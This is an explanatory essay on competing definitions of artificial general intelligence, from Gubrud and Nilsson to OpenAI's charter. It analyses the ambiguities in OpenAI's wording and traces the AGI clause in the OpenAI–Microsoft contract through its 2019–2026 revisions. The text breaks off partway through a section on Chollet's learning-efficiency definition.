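# How AI developers define artificial general intelligence, and what the definitions do to claims and accountability

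## Where the term came from, and how OpenAI defined it in 2018

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad abilities at or above some human standard. Several developers, including OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, have said they intend to build it. They disagree about which abilities count and which humans set the standard, and some have changed their wording over the years. The differences matter because companies have tied promises, contracts and research goals to AGI, and forecasters have predicted when it will arrive. A single system can be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to, people could accept every measurement of the model and still disagree about the claim.

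### The term before OpenAI

In November 1997, Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of artificial general intelligence in a paper on nanotechnology and international security for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reproduces his wording. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. His definition both compares machines with the brain and specifies where they could replace people.

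Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) and other researchers adopted the term in the 2000s to distinguish their work from "narrow AI", meaning programs that do one thing well. The standard example was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. They also preferred the term to "human-level intelligence", since they were not necessarily trying to copy the human brain. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as an iconoclastic community with roots in the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when researchers could lose their reputations for talking about thinking machines. Goertzel told Musser that he considers the human level "an arbitrary point". These early users cared more about generality than about the comparison with people, which they used for convenience.

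The comparison with paid work came from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research. In a 2005 article, of which the Foresight Institute has published a long extract, he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, with the "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do "acceptably". He gave a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, an employment listing, ranging from financial examiner, paralegal and computer programmer to roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker and hand packer. At least eight are manual jobs. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and answered that humans do all of those things, so "human-level" should mean at least that. Nilsson later included the employment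 test in his Stanford lecture slides, directly after the Turing test.

Nilsson's article contains a second formulation, which *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes at length. Real human-level AI, Nilsson claimed, would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He argued that researchers should pursue this by building general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, much as a new employee does, rather than a special-purpose program for each occupation. Adams and colleagues, a group of twelve that included Goertzel, adopted this as their "pragmatic goal". Human intelligence is so varied that a complete, fine-grained measure seemed to them practically impossible, and a high-level goal was the best the group could agree on.

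Nilsson's article contains an ambiguity that has caused trouble since. He counts jobs in his test but tasks in his claim about automation, and the two counts can differ greatly for the same machine.

### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and published its charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced this wording to an archived copy from March 2019 and found no change since.

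OpenAI's definition clearly resembles Nilsson's "tasks that humans perform for pay", although OpenAI credits nobody and may have arrived at the wording independently. Nilsson treated the automation of paid work as a consequence of human-level AI, but OpenAI made it the definition of AGI. Under that definition, how a system learns, or whether it understands anything, doesn't affect whether it is AGI. OpenAI also requires better than human performance, while Nilsson required only acceptable performance.

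There is a good argument for defining AGI this way. People can apply the definition without a theory of intelligence, and outsiders can check claims against data the developer did not produce, because statistical offices already count jobs, hours and wages. But an operational definition, which tells an observer what to look for, has to specify its terms, and every phrase of the charter's definition leaves something unspecified.

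The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes tools that a person has to operate. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person could for at least a decade, and that Excel solves complex financial equations instantly, yet neither counts as AGI. OpenAI did not specify how much human involvement is too much. A system might run for an hour or for three months before someone has to step in, and a manager might approve every result or spot-check one in a hundred. A system that takes its goals from a person is presumably not disqualified, since even a very capable employee does the same, but the charter does not address this. METR, by contrast, specifies a duration in its working definition, which includes complex projects lasting months.

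Read loosely, the plural "systems" allows a set of specialised programs, one for tax returns and another for radiology, to qualify if together they beat people at most work, even if each can do only one job. Nilsson had explicitly ruled that out, as had Adams and colleagues, who required that new tasks not call for reprogramming. OpenAI has used both the plural and the singular, which sets a much higher bar. In a later post on why its corporate structure had to change, OpenAI gave the definition in a footnote as "a highly autonomous system", while the main text described the mission as a continuous objective rather than the building of any one system.

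The phrase "outperform humans" also leaves the comparison group open. Fletcher and Khan list the possibilities: the best human at each task, a person picked at random, an average over humanity, or many people working together. For most skilled work, this choice matters more than anything else. Most adults cannot draft a merger agreement or repair a small engine, so outperforming a randomly chosen adult at these tasks is easy, while outperforming the best lawyer or mechanic is much harder. "Outperform" could also refer to speed, quality or cost. Goertzel told Musser that he had been using GPT-6 Astra and that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. The model therefore outperforms him if speed counts, but not if only the quality of the result does. An employer might not call a system better if it writes a slightly better report for ten times the salary.

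It is also unclear whether a system has to outperform humans in a test or in the economy. Nilsson's test concerns what machines *can* do. Fletcher and Khan describe a measure closer to actual use, proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann says that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, will have arrived when AI can pass this test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. An employer's decision to hire reflects things that a test misses, such as reliability over weeks and how much trouble the candidate is to work with. But large-scale adoption also depends on factors other than ability, including law, habit and trust. A system could be good enough years before this showed up in employment statistics, and a definition based on those statistics would date AGI's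 arrival years later.

Mann's 50% is the natural reading of "most", though some readers take the word to mean something closer to "nearly all". Musser notes that how general a system is and how well it performs are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The charter combines the two into a single measure, the share of work at which a system outperforms humans. With a 50% threshold, a system that beats everyone at 55% of work and fails at the rest would qualify, while one that nearly matches the best human at everything but surpasses people at nothing would not.

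The charter's phrase "economically valuable work" ordinarily means work that someone pays for. That excludes looking after one's own parents but includes a home health aide doing the same things for a wage. Measuring a share of work also requires a unit. One can count tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and each gives weight to different people. Counting by wages gives an hour of a surgeon's time as much weight as many hours of a dishwasher's. Counting hours or workers across the whole world includes a great deal of farm labour that adds very little in dollars. Mann's phrase "money-weighted jobs" is a rare example of an explicit choice of unit. The charter also doesn't specify a country or a year.

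### Does the charter exclude physical work?

The charter does not mention physical, manual or cognitive work, and it contains no exceptions. Cleaning, roofing and nursing are economically valuable work in the normal sense of those words, so they count under the charter's definition. The charter is commonly read as covering only cognitive work, or work that a person can do at a computer, but the text does not support that reading.

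Some other definitions of AGI exclude physical work, but OpenAI's charter does not. METR states that it uses AGI for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". Researchers at Google DeepMind built a scale of AGI levels in 2023 and, as METR reports, limited the comparison to non-physical tasks. Google's wording, which Fletcher and Khan quote, is "most cognitive tasks". They had reasons to narrow the question, since robotics may lag software by years and a system that could do all desk work would matter enormously even if it could do no physical work. The exclusion also departs from the older tradition, in which Gubrud wrote about factories and Nilsson about dishwashers. Testing a system on desk work alone therefore applies an easier definition than the charter's.

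### One system and three results

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose "most" means more than half, and that in some country computer work earns 60% of all wages and physical work earns the other 40%. A new system outperforms human workers at 70% of the computer work, measured by wages, and at none of the physical work.

| What counts | Share at which the system beats people | More than half? |
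|---|---|---|
| Computer work only, by wages | 70% | Yes |
| All paid work, by wages | 42% | No |
| All paid work, by jobs in which the system can do nearly every task | about 10% | No |

The 42% is 70% of 60%. To pass half of all wages without doing physical work, the system would have to beat people at more than five-sixths of the computer work. In a country where computer work accounted for less than half of wages, no purely digital system could qualify.

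The large fall from 70% to 10% in the last row comes from the way jobs bundle tasks. Suppose every computer job consists of ten equally valuable tasks, and the system has an independent 70% chance of doing each one better than people. The chance that it does all ten better is 0.7 to the tenth power, a little under 3%. The chance that it does at least nine better is about 15%. If six jobs in ten are computer jobs, the system covers nearly every task in about 9% of all jobs. Real tasks are not independent, so the true figure would depend on how the system's weaknesses cluster. If they were all in a few occupations, the system could do whole jobs much more often. If every job included a task it couldn't do better than people, such as handling a difficult client or running an errand across town, the share of jobs could be close to zero while the share of tasks stayed at 70%.

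None of the three rows is a mistake. An employer who wants to know how much of the payroll could be automated would look at wages, and a worker who wants to know whether their job will survive would look at whole jobs. The charter's wording best supports the second row, because it covers all work and "valuable" suggests weighting by money, but a determined reader could defend the third. Only the first requires words that the charter doesn't contain. A developer who wanted to announce AGI would nonetheless find the first row the most convenient, and one who would lose something by announcing it could choose either of the other two.

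### When automated work becomes cheap

Even if everyone agreed on the unit and the comparison group, the definition would be hard to apply because automation changes what work is worth. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of the task falls, people stop earning a living from it, and it may no longer count as "economically valuable work," leaving the system still short of the definition.

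If total wages are 100, the invented system outperforms humans at work worth 42. Employers adopt it, and competition cuts the price of that work by nine-tenths, to 4.2, while the other 58 stays the same. Paid work now totals 62.2, and the system outperforms humans at 4.2 of it, or about 7%, even though it has not become any worse. If the displaced workers move into new work worth another 42 that the system cannot do, its share drops to 4%.

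More generally, suppose a system beats people at a share *x* of all work, measured by value at the old prices, and the price of that work then falls to a fraction *p* of its old level. At the new prices, the system's share is *px* / (*px* + 1 − *x*), which exceeds half only if *x* is greater than 1 / (1 + *p*). If the price falls by 90%, the system would have to beat people at about 91% of work at the old prices to reach half at the new ones.

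Roughly 80% of the workforce was in agriculture two centuries ago, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*. After a long run of mechanisation, only a few percent work in it now. Nobody concluded that machines had come to do most valuable work, because by then most valuable work was outside agriculture. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, describes a similar pattern where AI has had a large effect so far, with people moving to different tasks, many of them new, such as setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and curating their training material.

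The arithmetic above is a bad case, and the effect may be smaller for two reasons. First, cheaper work often finds more buyers, so total spending on it may fall by much less than the price, or even rise. Second, work can be valuable without being expensive, just as grain is cheap but everyone depends on it. Measuring value by the benefit to buyers, rather than by what they pay, would show far less change, though benefit is much harder to measure than wages. The timing of the test also matters. Prices change only after employers adopt a system, so testing its abilities on the day of release, at that day's prices, mostly avoids the problem, while a definition that requires adoption is fully exposed to it.

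The obvious solution is to hold the set of jobs and their wages constant from a base year. One could take the occupations of 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter, and ask whether a system beats people at most of that work. Nilsson's sample from a job bank was roughly this kind of fixed list. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, by pricing the same basket of goods each year.

A fixed list of work does stop the drift, because automated work keeps its old weight and a system that once qualified cannot lose its status by succeeding commercially. But the list ages, and the definition then becomes too easy to meet. Driverless farm machinery could outperform humans at most of the economically valuable work on a list from two centuries ago, but no one would call it generally intelligent. A list from 2018 will age in the same way, probably faster. Job titles stay on it while the work changes.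 A programmer's day in 2018 had little in common with one in 2026, and supervising AI systems is hardly on the list at all. A system might therefore meet the definition while people earn their living from things it cannot do. An interested party could also change the result by choosing a different year.

So using a base year solves the problem of prices but not of generality. Nilsson's requirement that the system be educable seems a better test of generality. A system that can learn whatever job comes along next, including jobs that did not exist when the list was written, is general in the sense that the researchers of the 2000s cared about. No list of existing jobs can establish that by itself. The charter has no such requirement.

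### What OpenAI promised on the strength of the word

The looseness of the definition matters because OpenAI based important commitments on it. The charter says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The company would try to build AGI itself but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages affairs on another's behalf. The charter took on a more formal role in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. OpenAI gave the new entity a primary fiduciary obligation to advance the charter's aims, put it under the control of the nonprofit's board, and had all investors and employees sign agreements to that effect.

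OpenAI made an unusual promise in the charter to help a rival under certain conditions. It wrote that it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development that would leave no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the specifics case by case, and it gave a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what a typical trigger "might be". The charter does not specify who would decide whether a rival is value-aligned or estimate its chance of success.

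The trigger depends on the chance of reaching AGI, so every open question in the definition also affects the trigger. Well-informed observers might give a rival an 80% chance of beating people at most computer work within two years, but only a 10% chance of beating them at most work of every kind. If AGI is read narrowly to mean computer work, the condition is clearly met and OpenAI should stop competing, but under the charter's own wording the chance is far too low. OpenAI could act in good faith on either reading, and an outsider would have a hard time proving a breach. Attempts to enforce the charter in court face the same difficulty.

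OpenAI has not kept to one definition. Its 2023 statement on preparing for AGI restated the mission but described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording drops the charter's references to work and autonomy, as well as the word "most". "Generally" can mean across the board or merely on the whole, and there are no official statistics on who is smarter. A system without a body might be smarter than any human and still fail the charter's test, because so much paid work is physical. The same statement called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". That is a reasonable description of how the technology is likely to develop, but it fits poorly with the charter's promise to assist others. That promise takes effect when someone gets close to AGI, so it needs a defined point on the continuum. The 2023 statement still referred to the promise,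 and presented it as one of the ways OpenAI had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

Three years later, in a comparable text called *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission as chief executive and listed five principles, but he did not define AGI or repeat the promise to stop competing. The closest he came was to say he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is much weaker than a commitment to stand down. OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, which remained on its website in 2026, so the promise formally stands.

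For some years, OpenAI left it to its nonprofit's board, which then had six members, to decide when AGI had arrived. The company's page on corporate structure stated that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", a sentence that both Gizmodo and Fortune (2024) quoted. VentureBeat asked what it would mean for six people to decide this for OpenAI and, in effect, for the world, when nobody agrees on the definition. Neither the charter nor the quoted sentence gives the board a test to apply, a list of evidence to consider or a duty to explain its decision. The board could have used any definition in the table above. A finding that AGI had arrived would have had an immediate commercial effect, because OpenAI's licences to Microsoft covered only technology that came before AGI.

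The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the reorganisation announced in October 2025, no longer includes that sentence and has no other statement about who determines when OpenAI has reached AGI. It explains how the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace the directors of the business.

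## 2019 to 2026: AGI as a condition in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract that OpenAI signed with Microsoft in July 2019 made the board's power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI worth money. The companies revised the AGI terms in 2023, October 2025 and April 2026, each time changing who would decide, what the test was or what Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI never publicly declared AGI under any version, but the clause still affected both companies because OpenAI might have used it.

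### The 2019 licence

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and its Azure business became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. To pay for more computing, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI (2019) considered building a product the obvious way to raise the money, but said this "would mean changing our focus". In 2020 Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI has said that this licence would also expire once it achieved AGI.

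In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field of study "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one person could. This differs from the charter's definition. A system could meet Brockman's description without being able to clean a kitchen, while one that did most ordinary jobs better than the people who hold them could still not meet it, if it hadn't reached the level of the best experts in any field.

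The contract stayed confidential until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a short item from The Verge, the 36-page agreement uses the charter's definition but in the singular, "a highly autonomous system". This wording made it harder for OpenAI to end the licence with a collection of specialised programs.

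Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been achieved. After a declaration, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, as Ticong (2025) explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the condition was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a newsletter article, similarly says it was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse.

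Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case. Those decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Microsoft could therefore block a reorganisation of the company, though OpenAI's board could still declare AGI without its consent.

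### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023 under terms that the two companies did not publish. In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

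The figure came from the structure of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns. If the profit test equalled that cap, OpenAI would reach AGI when its technology could pay the early investors everything they were due. This is a strange definition of intelligence, but it makes some sense as a rule for ending a partnership, because the investors keep their rights until the technology can repay them in full. Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Willison quotes, had imagined something similar in 2023, with OpenAI's board handing the investors a cheque for their capped return, saying goodbye and going back to running the company for humanity.

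Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email published by GeekWire that OpenAI's cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". Because the cap was so high, OpenAI could hardly reach the threshold for AGI once the companies tied the two together.

The limit also grew. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in the Musk case in May 2026, GeekWire reported on a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote showed an increase of 20% a year starting in 2025. The Decoder gives the same $92 billion as Microsoft's maximum entitlement in 2023 and adds that the figure had since risen. If the AGI test followed the limit, four annual increases would have raised Microsoft's part to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴), so a system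 that just qualified in 2024 could have fallen well short in 2028 without getting any worse.

Reports differ on whether the profit test replaced the charter's test or was added to it. Willison treats it as the new definition, and so does Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*. The Decoder, summarising the same report from The Information in December 2024, says a system had to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the returns. The Decoder's June 2025 article instead says the 2023 agreement expanded the original clause with a new term, "Sufficient AGI". It says Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits. Ticong likewise describes a declaration of AGI and a profit threshold as alternatives.

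The disagreement is about whether the profit test is a necessary condition ("only when") or a sufficient one ("if"). On the first reading, OpenAI must pass the profit test, and perhaps other tests, to reach AGI. On the second, passing it is enough to end Microsoft's exclusive rights, which gives OpenAI a second way to end them.

Two invented cases show how far profit and capability can diverge. In the first, OpenAI builds a system that outperforms people at nearly all work, but four rivals release equally good systems within months, and one gives its system away. Customers save enormous sums. OpenAI sells $300 billion worth of services a year but keeps only 1% as profit, so it would need 33 years to make $100 billion. In the second, OpenAI builds a program that only chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a website. Nobody can copy it, and it makes $10 billion in profit a year,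 reaching $100 billion in ten years.

| How the 2023 terms worked | General system with thin profits | Narrow program with huge profits |
|---|---|---|
| The profit test replaced the charter's test | Not AGI | AGI |
| OpenAI had to pass both tests | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Either test was enough | AGI | AGI |

Profit depends on competition as well as on what a system can do, so a profit test for general intelligence gives the wrong answer in both cases. Requiring a system to pass both tests excludes the advertising program, but it also excludes the general system, which the 2019 clause was meant to keep out of a single company's control. The third row is supported by the most detailed reporting, which includes the new term's name and who would apply it. Without the text of the 2023 agreement, nobody outside the companies and their investors can be sure what it says.

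It is also unclear how much Microsoft would have lost. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) says instead that Microsoft's access to the technology would be void. Microsoft tried to remove the clause in 2025, which suggests that it had something substantial to lose.

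### Ability to earn $100 billion

The reported test required the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, and The Decoder confirms that OpenAI would not have had to earn them first. Many commentators missed this. Thurrott took the clause to mean that OpenAI had to make the money, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", since OpenAI had never made a profit and expected revenue of roughly $4 billion in 2024. If OpenAI did have to earn the profits first, that conclusion would be about right, because it did not expect an annual profit until 2029 and could hardly have accumulated $100 billion before the licence ran out in 2030.

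If the ability to earn the profit is enough, the board could in principle have made its determination on the day a model finished training. But it would have had to rely on a forecast, which accountants can't verify as they can past profits, and which depends on assumptions about prices, competitors, running costs and the period covered. The published descriptions mention *total* profits without giving a period. An unremarkable product that earns $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in twenty years, and a forecaster who assumes no serious competitors could predict reaching that total much sooner.

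Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI's board would decide whether a system qualified, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding. Because the choice of method could largely determine the result, Microsoft had nearly an equal say in whether the profit test was met, a role the original clause did not give it.

### The negotiations of 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year. According to GeekWire, neither the conversion nor the funding could go ahead without Microsoft's approval.

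Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights beyond 2030. OpenAI wanted to reduce the 20% of its revenue that it paid Microsoft, and refused to give up the clause. According to The Decoder, one compromise under discussion was to keep the clause but replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold.

The two chief executives also disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman suggested it was within sight. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella dismissed "AGI hype" and said the real test would be global economic growth of 10% a year. That test measures adoption rather than capability, and passing it would mean roughly tripling the world economy's growth rate.

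Each man's view suited his company's position in the negotiations. Suppose Microsoft valued access to OpenAI's technology after AGI at $100 billion. If it saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would declare AGI and that the declaration would be upheld, it would gain up to $30 billion by removing the clause. At a 3% chance, it would gain up to $3 billion. OpenAI could therefore ask for more if AGI seemed near, and Microsoft could offer less if it seemed distant. Both men may have believed what they said, but these incentives make their 2025 statements poor evidence of how close AGI was.

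### October 2025: the expert panel

The companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. It also listed each company's rights under the agreement, only some of which depended on AGI.

| Term | What AGI would change |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | They would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
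| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | The arrangement would end when the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's exclusive right to host its API | Both would last only "until" AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Nothing: they ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft built AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property | They applied only before a declaration |

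The API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI counted confidential methods as research, along with models meant only for internal use. It did not count model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and adjusting models, so Microsoft would have kept its rights to these.

The most important change is in the fourth row. The 2019 clause was meant to exclude AGI from Microsoft's licence, but the new agreement included it, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. Microsoft could still have lost research methods, exclusivity and future payments if AGI were declared, but not the models themselves. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth about $135 billion, and Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft appeared to have extracted significant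 concessions.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the earlier contract barred Microsoft from doing so until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do this before a declaration of AGI, its models would have to stay under limits on computing power. OpenAI described the limits as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, but published no numbers. Because a declaration would lift the limits, Microsoft had something to gain from one for the first time.

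In OpenAI's wording, OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies the declaration. Some accounts overstate the panel's role, including GeekWire's, which says the panel would now have to make any declaration itself. Nothing in the announcement allowed the panel to begin an inquiry, or Microsoft to request one. The panel could therefore stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

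The companies published almost nothing else about the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that they did not say who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. They also did not say who would choose the members, whether the panel's decision had to be unanimous, what evidence OpenAI would have to provide or whether the losing side could appeal. When Altman and Nadella discussed the agreement on a podcast, they had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it.

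Independent experts would have removed one source of bias, but they would still have needed a test for AGI, because honest experts could apply the charter's wording to the same system and reach opposite conclusions. If the contract left the interpretation to the panel, whoever appointed its members would have had a good deal of influence over the result.

It is also unclear what happened to the profit test. GeekWire reports that the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, which leaves a test based on Microsoft's maximum profit without a threshold. The companies have not said whether they dropped the test or replaced the maximum with a fixed sum.

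### February and April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which is Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and would become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that their own terms had not changed, including the "contractual definition" of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not give the definition.

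Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence to models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said it would keep paying Microsoft an unchanged share of its revenue until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but that the payments would now have an overall cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

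The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. He notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion, and Foley also read it this way. The October terms support this reading. Under them, OpenAI's payments were due to stop when the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights were due to last until AGI. The new terms set a fixed end date for the payments and ended the exclusive rights. Brockman said in September 2026 that no contractual trigger remained.

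The April announcement covers Microsoft's licence to "models and products" but does not mention two of the October terms: Microsoft's rights to research methods, which were due to end when the panel verified AGI, and the limits on Microsoft's computing power. The announcement alone does not show whether the companies removed these terms, gave them fixed dates or left them as they were. It also does not say whether the panel still exists, or whether anyone ever appointed its members.

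Neither the amended contract nor the 2023 agreement is public. More may come out if OpenAI sells shares to the public, since a company normally has to describe its most important contracts in its prospectus. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in May 2026. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027.

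### What each side gained or lost from a declaration

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board had a commercial reason to declare AGI early, because OpenAI could then sell its best technology without sharing it with Microsoft. Microsoft had the opposite interest. After October 2025 the stakes were smaller but easier to estimate. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so a 20% share came to about $4 billion a year, and the amount would grow with sales. A verified declaration of AGI would have ended these payments. As a shareholder, Microsoft would have recovered at most about 27 cents of each dollar it lost.

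OpenAI also had strong reasons not to declare AGI. Microsoft supplied its computing power and much of its money, and from late 2024 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring. If the board had declared AGI over Microsoft's objections, it would have risked losing its staff as well as its main supplier. November 2023 had already shown how hard it would be for the board to act against Microsoft's wishes. When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft created a subsidiary within a weekend to employ him and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Fortune reports that Microsoft helped drive the push that brought Altman back and led most of the old board to resign. Nadella later testified that he had objected to two candidates for the new board, though he said the board could have ignored him.

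OpenAI therefore gained more from being able to declare AGI than it would have from declaring it. It kept the clause until the autumn of 2025, then gave up most of it in the agreement that secured its restructuring. Microsoft similarly benefited from its veto without using it. According to GeekWire, Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. It didn't have to, because in 2025 it could withhold approval until the terms were acceptable.

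The worst outcome for the clause's original purpose would have been for OpenAI to build AGI and never declare it. Microsoft would then have received the system under the ordinary licence and had no reason to object, while the public had no right to ask for a declaration. The charter defined AGI loosely enough that the board could have justified its silence about almost any system.

The clause gave a nonprofit board the power to withhold a dangerous or extremely valuable technology from a large company, which was a real check on paper. It also created a conflict of interest, because the board that judged whether AGI had arrived also controlled a business that would profit from a yes but might lose its most important partner. The profit test added a second interested party by giving Microsoft a part in the decision. The panel was the companies' best answer to the conflict, but the agreement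 that introduced it also gave Microsoft the models regardless of what the panel decided. Most of the check was therefore gone by October 2025, six months before observers declared the clause dead.

The April amendment removed most of the remaining conflict. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether anyone calls a system AGI, so neither company has that reason to distort the definition. But the amendment also seems to have removed the only requirement that outside experts examine OpenAI's evidence before a declaration took effect. A false claim could once have led to a dispute with Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake. Microsoft now has little reason to object if OpenAI announces AGI, and as a shareholder it may even benefit if investors believe the announcement.

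## 2019 to 2026: Definitions by levels, test batteries and speed of learning

While OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated over a definition that involved profits, researchers elsewhere tried to define AGI by what a system can do or how fast it can learn. These definitions avoid the main problem with "economically valuable work", because a system's score on a memory test doesn't change when wages fall. But a developer can prepare a system for a known test, people disagree about which abilities it should cover, and someone has to decide whether a strong result in one area makes up for a failure in another.

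### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

AI researchers have often measured progress by comparing programs with people at board games and video games. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that these comparisons measure skill rather than intelligence. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can raise a system's skill at a task to any level. The resulting score is then little evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

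Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Roughly, a system rates higher if it becomes skilled at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and lower the more prior knowledge and practice it needs to do so. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. For the same reason, a high exam score is weak evidence of intelligence if the system has trained on thousands of similar exams.

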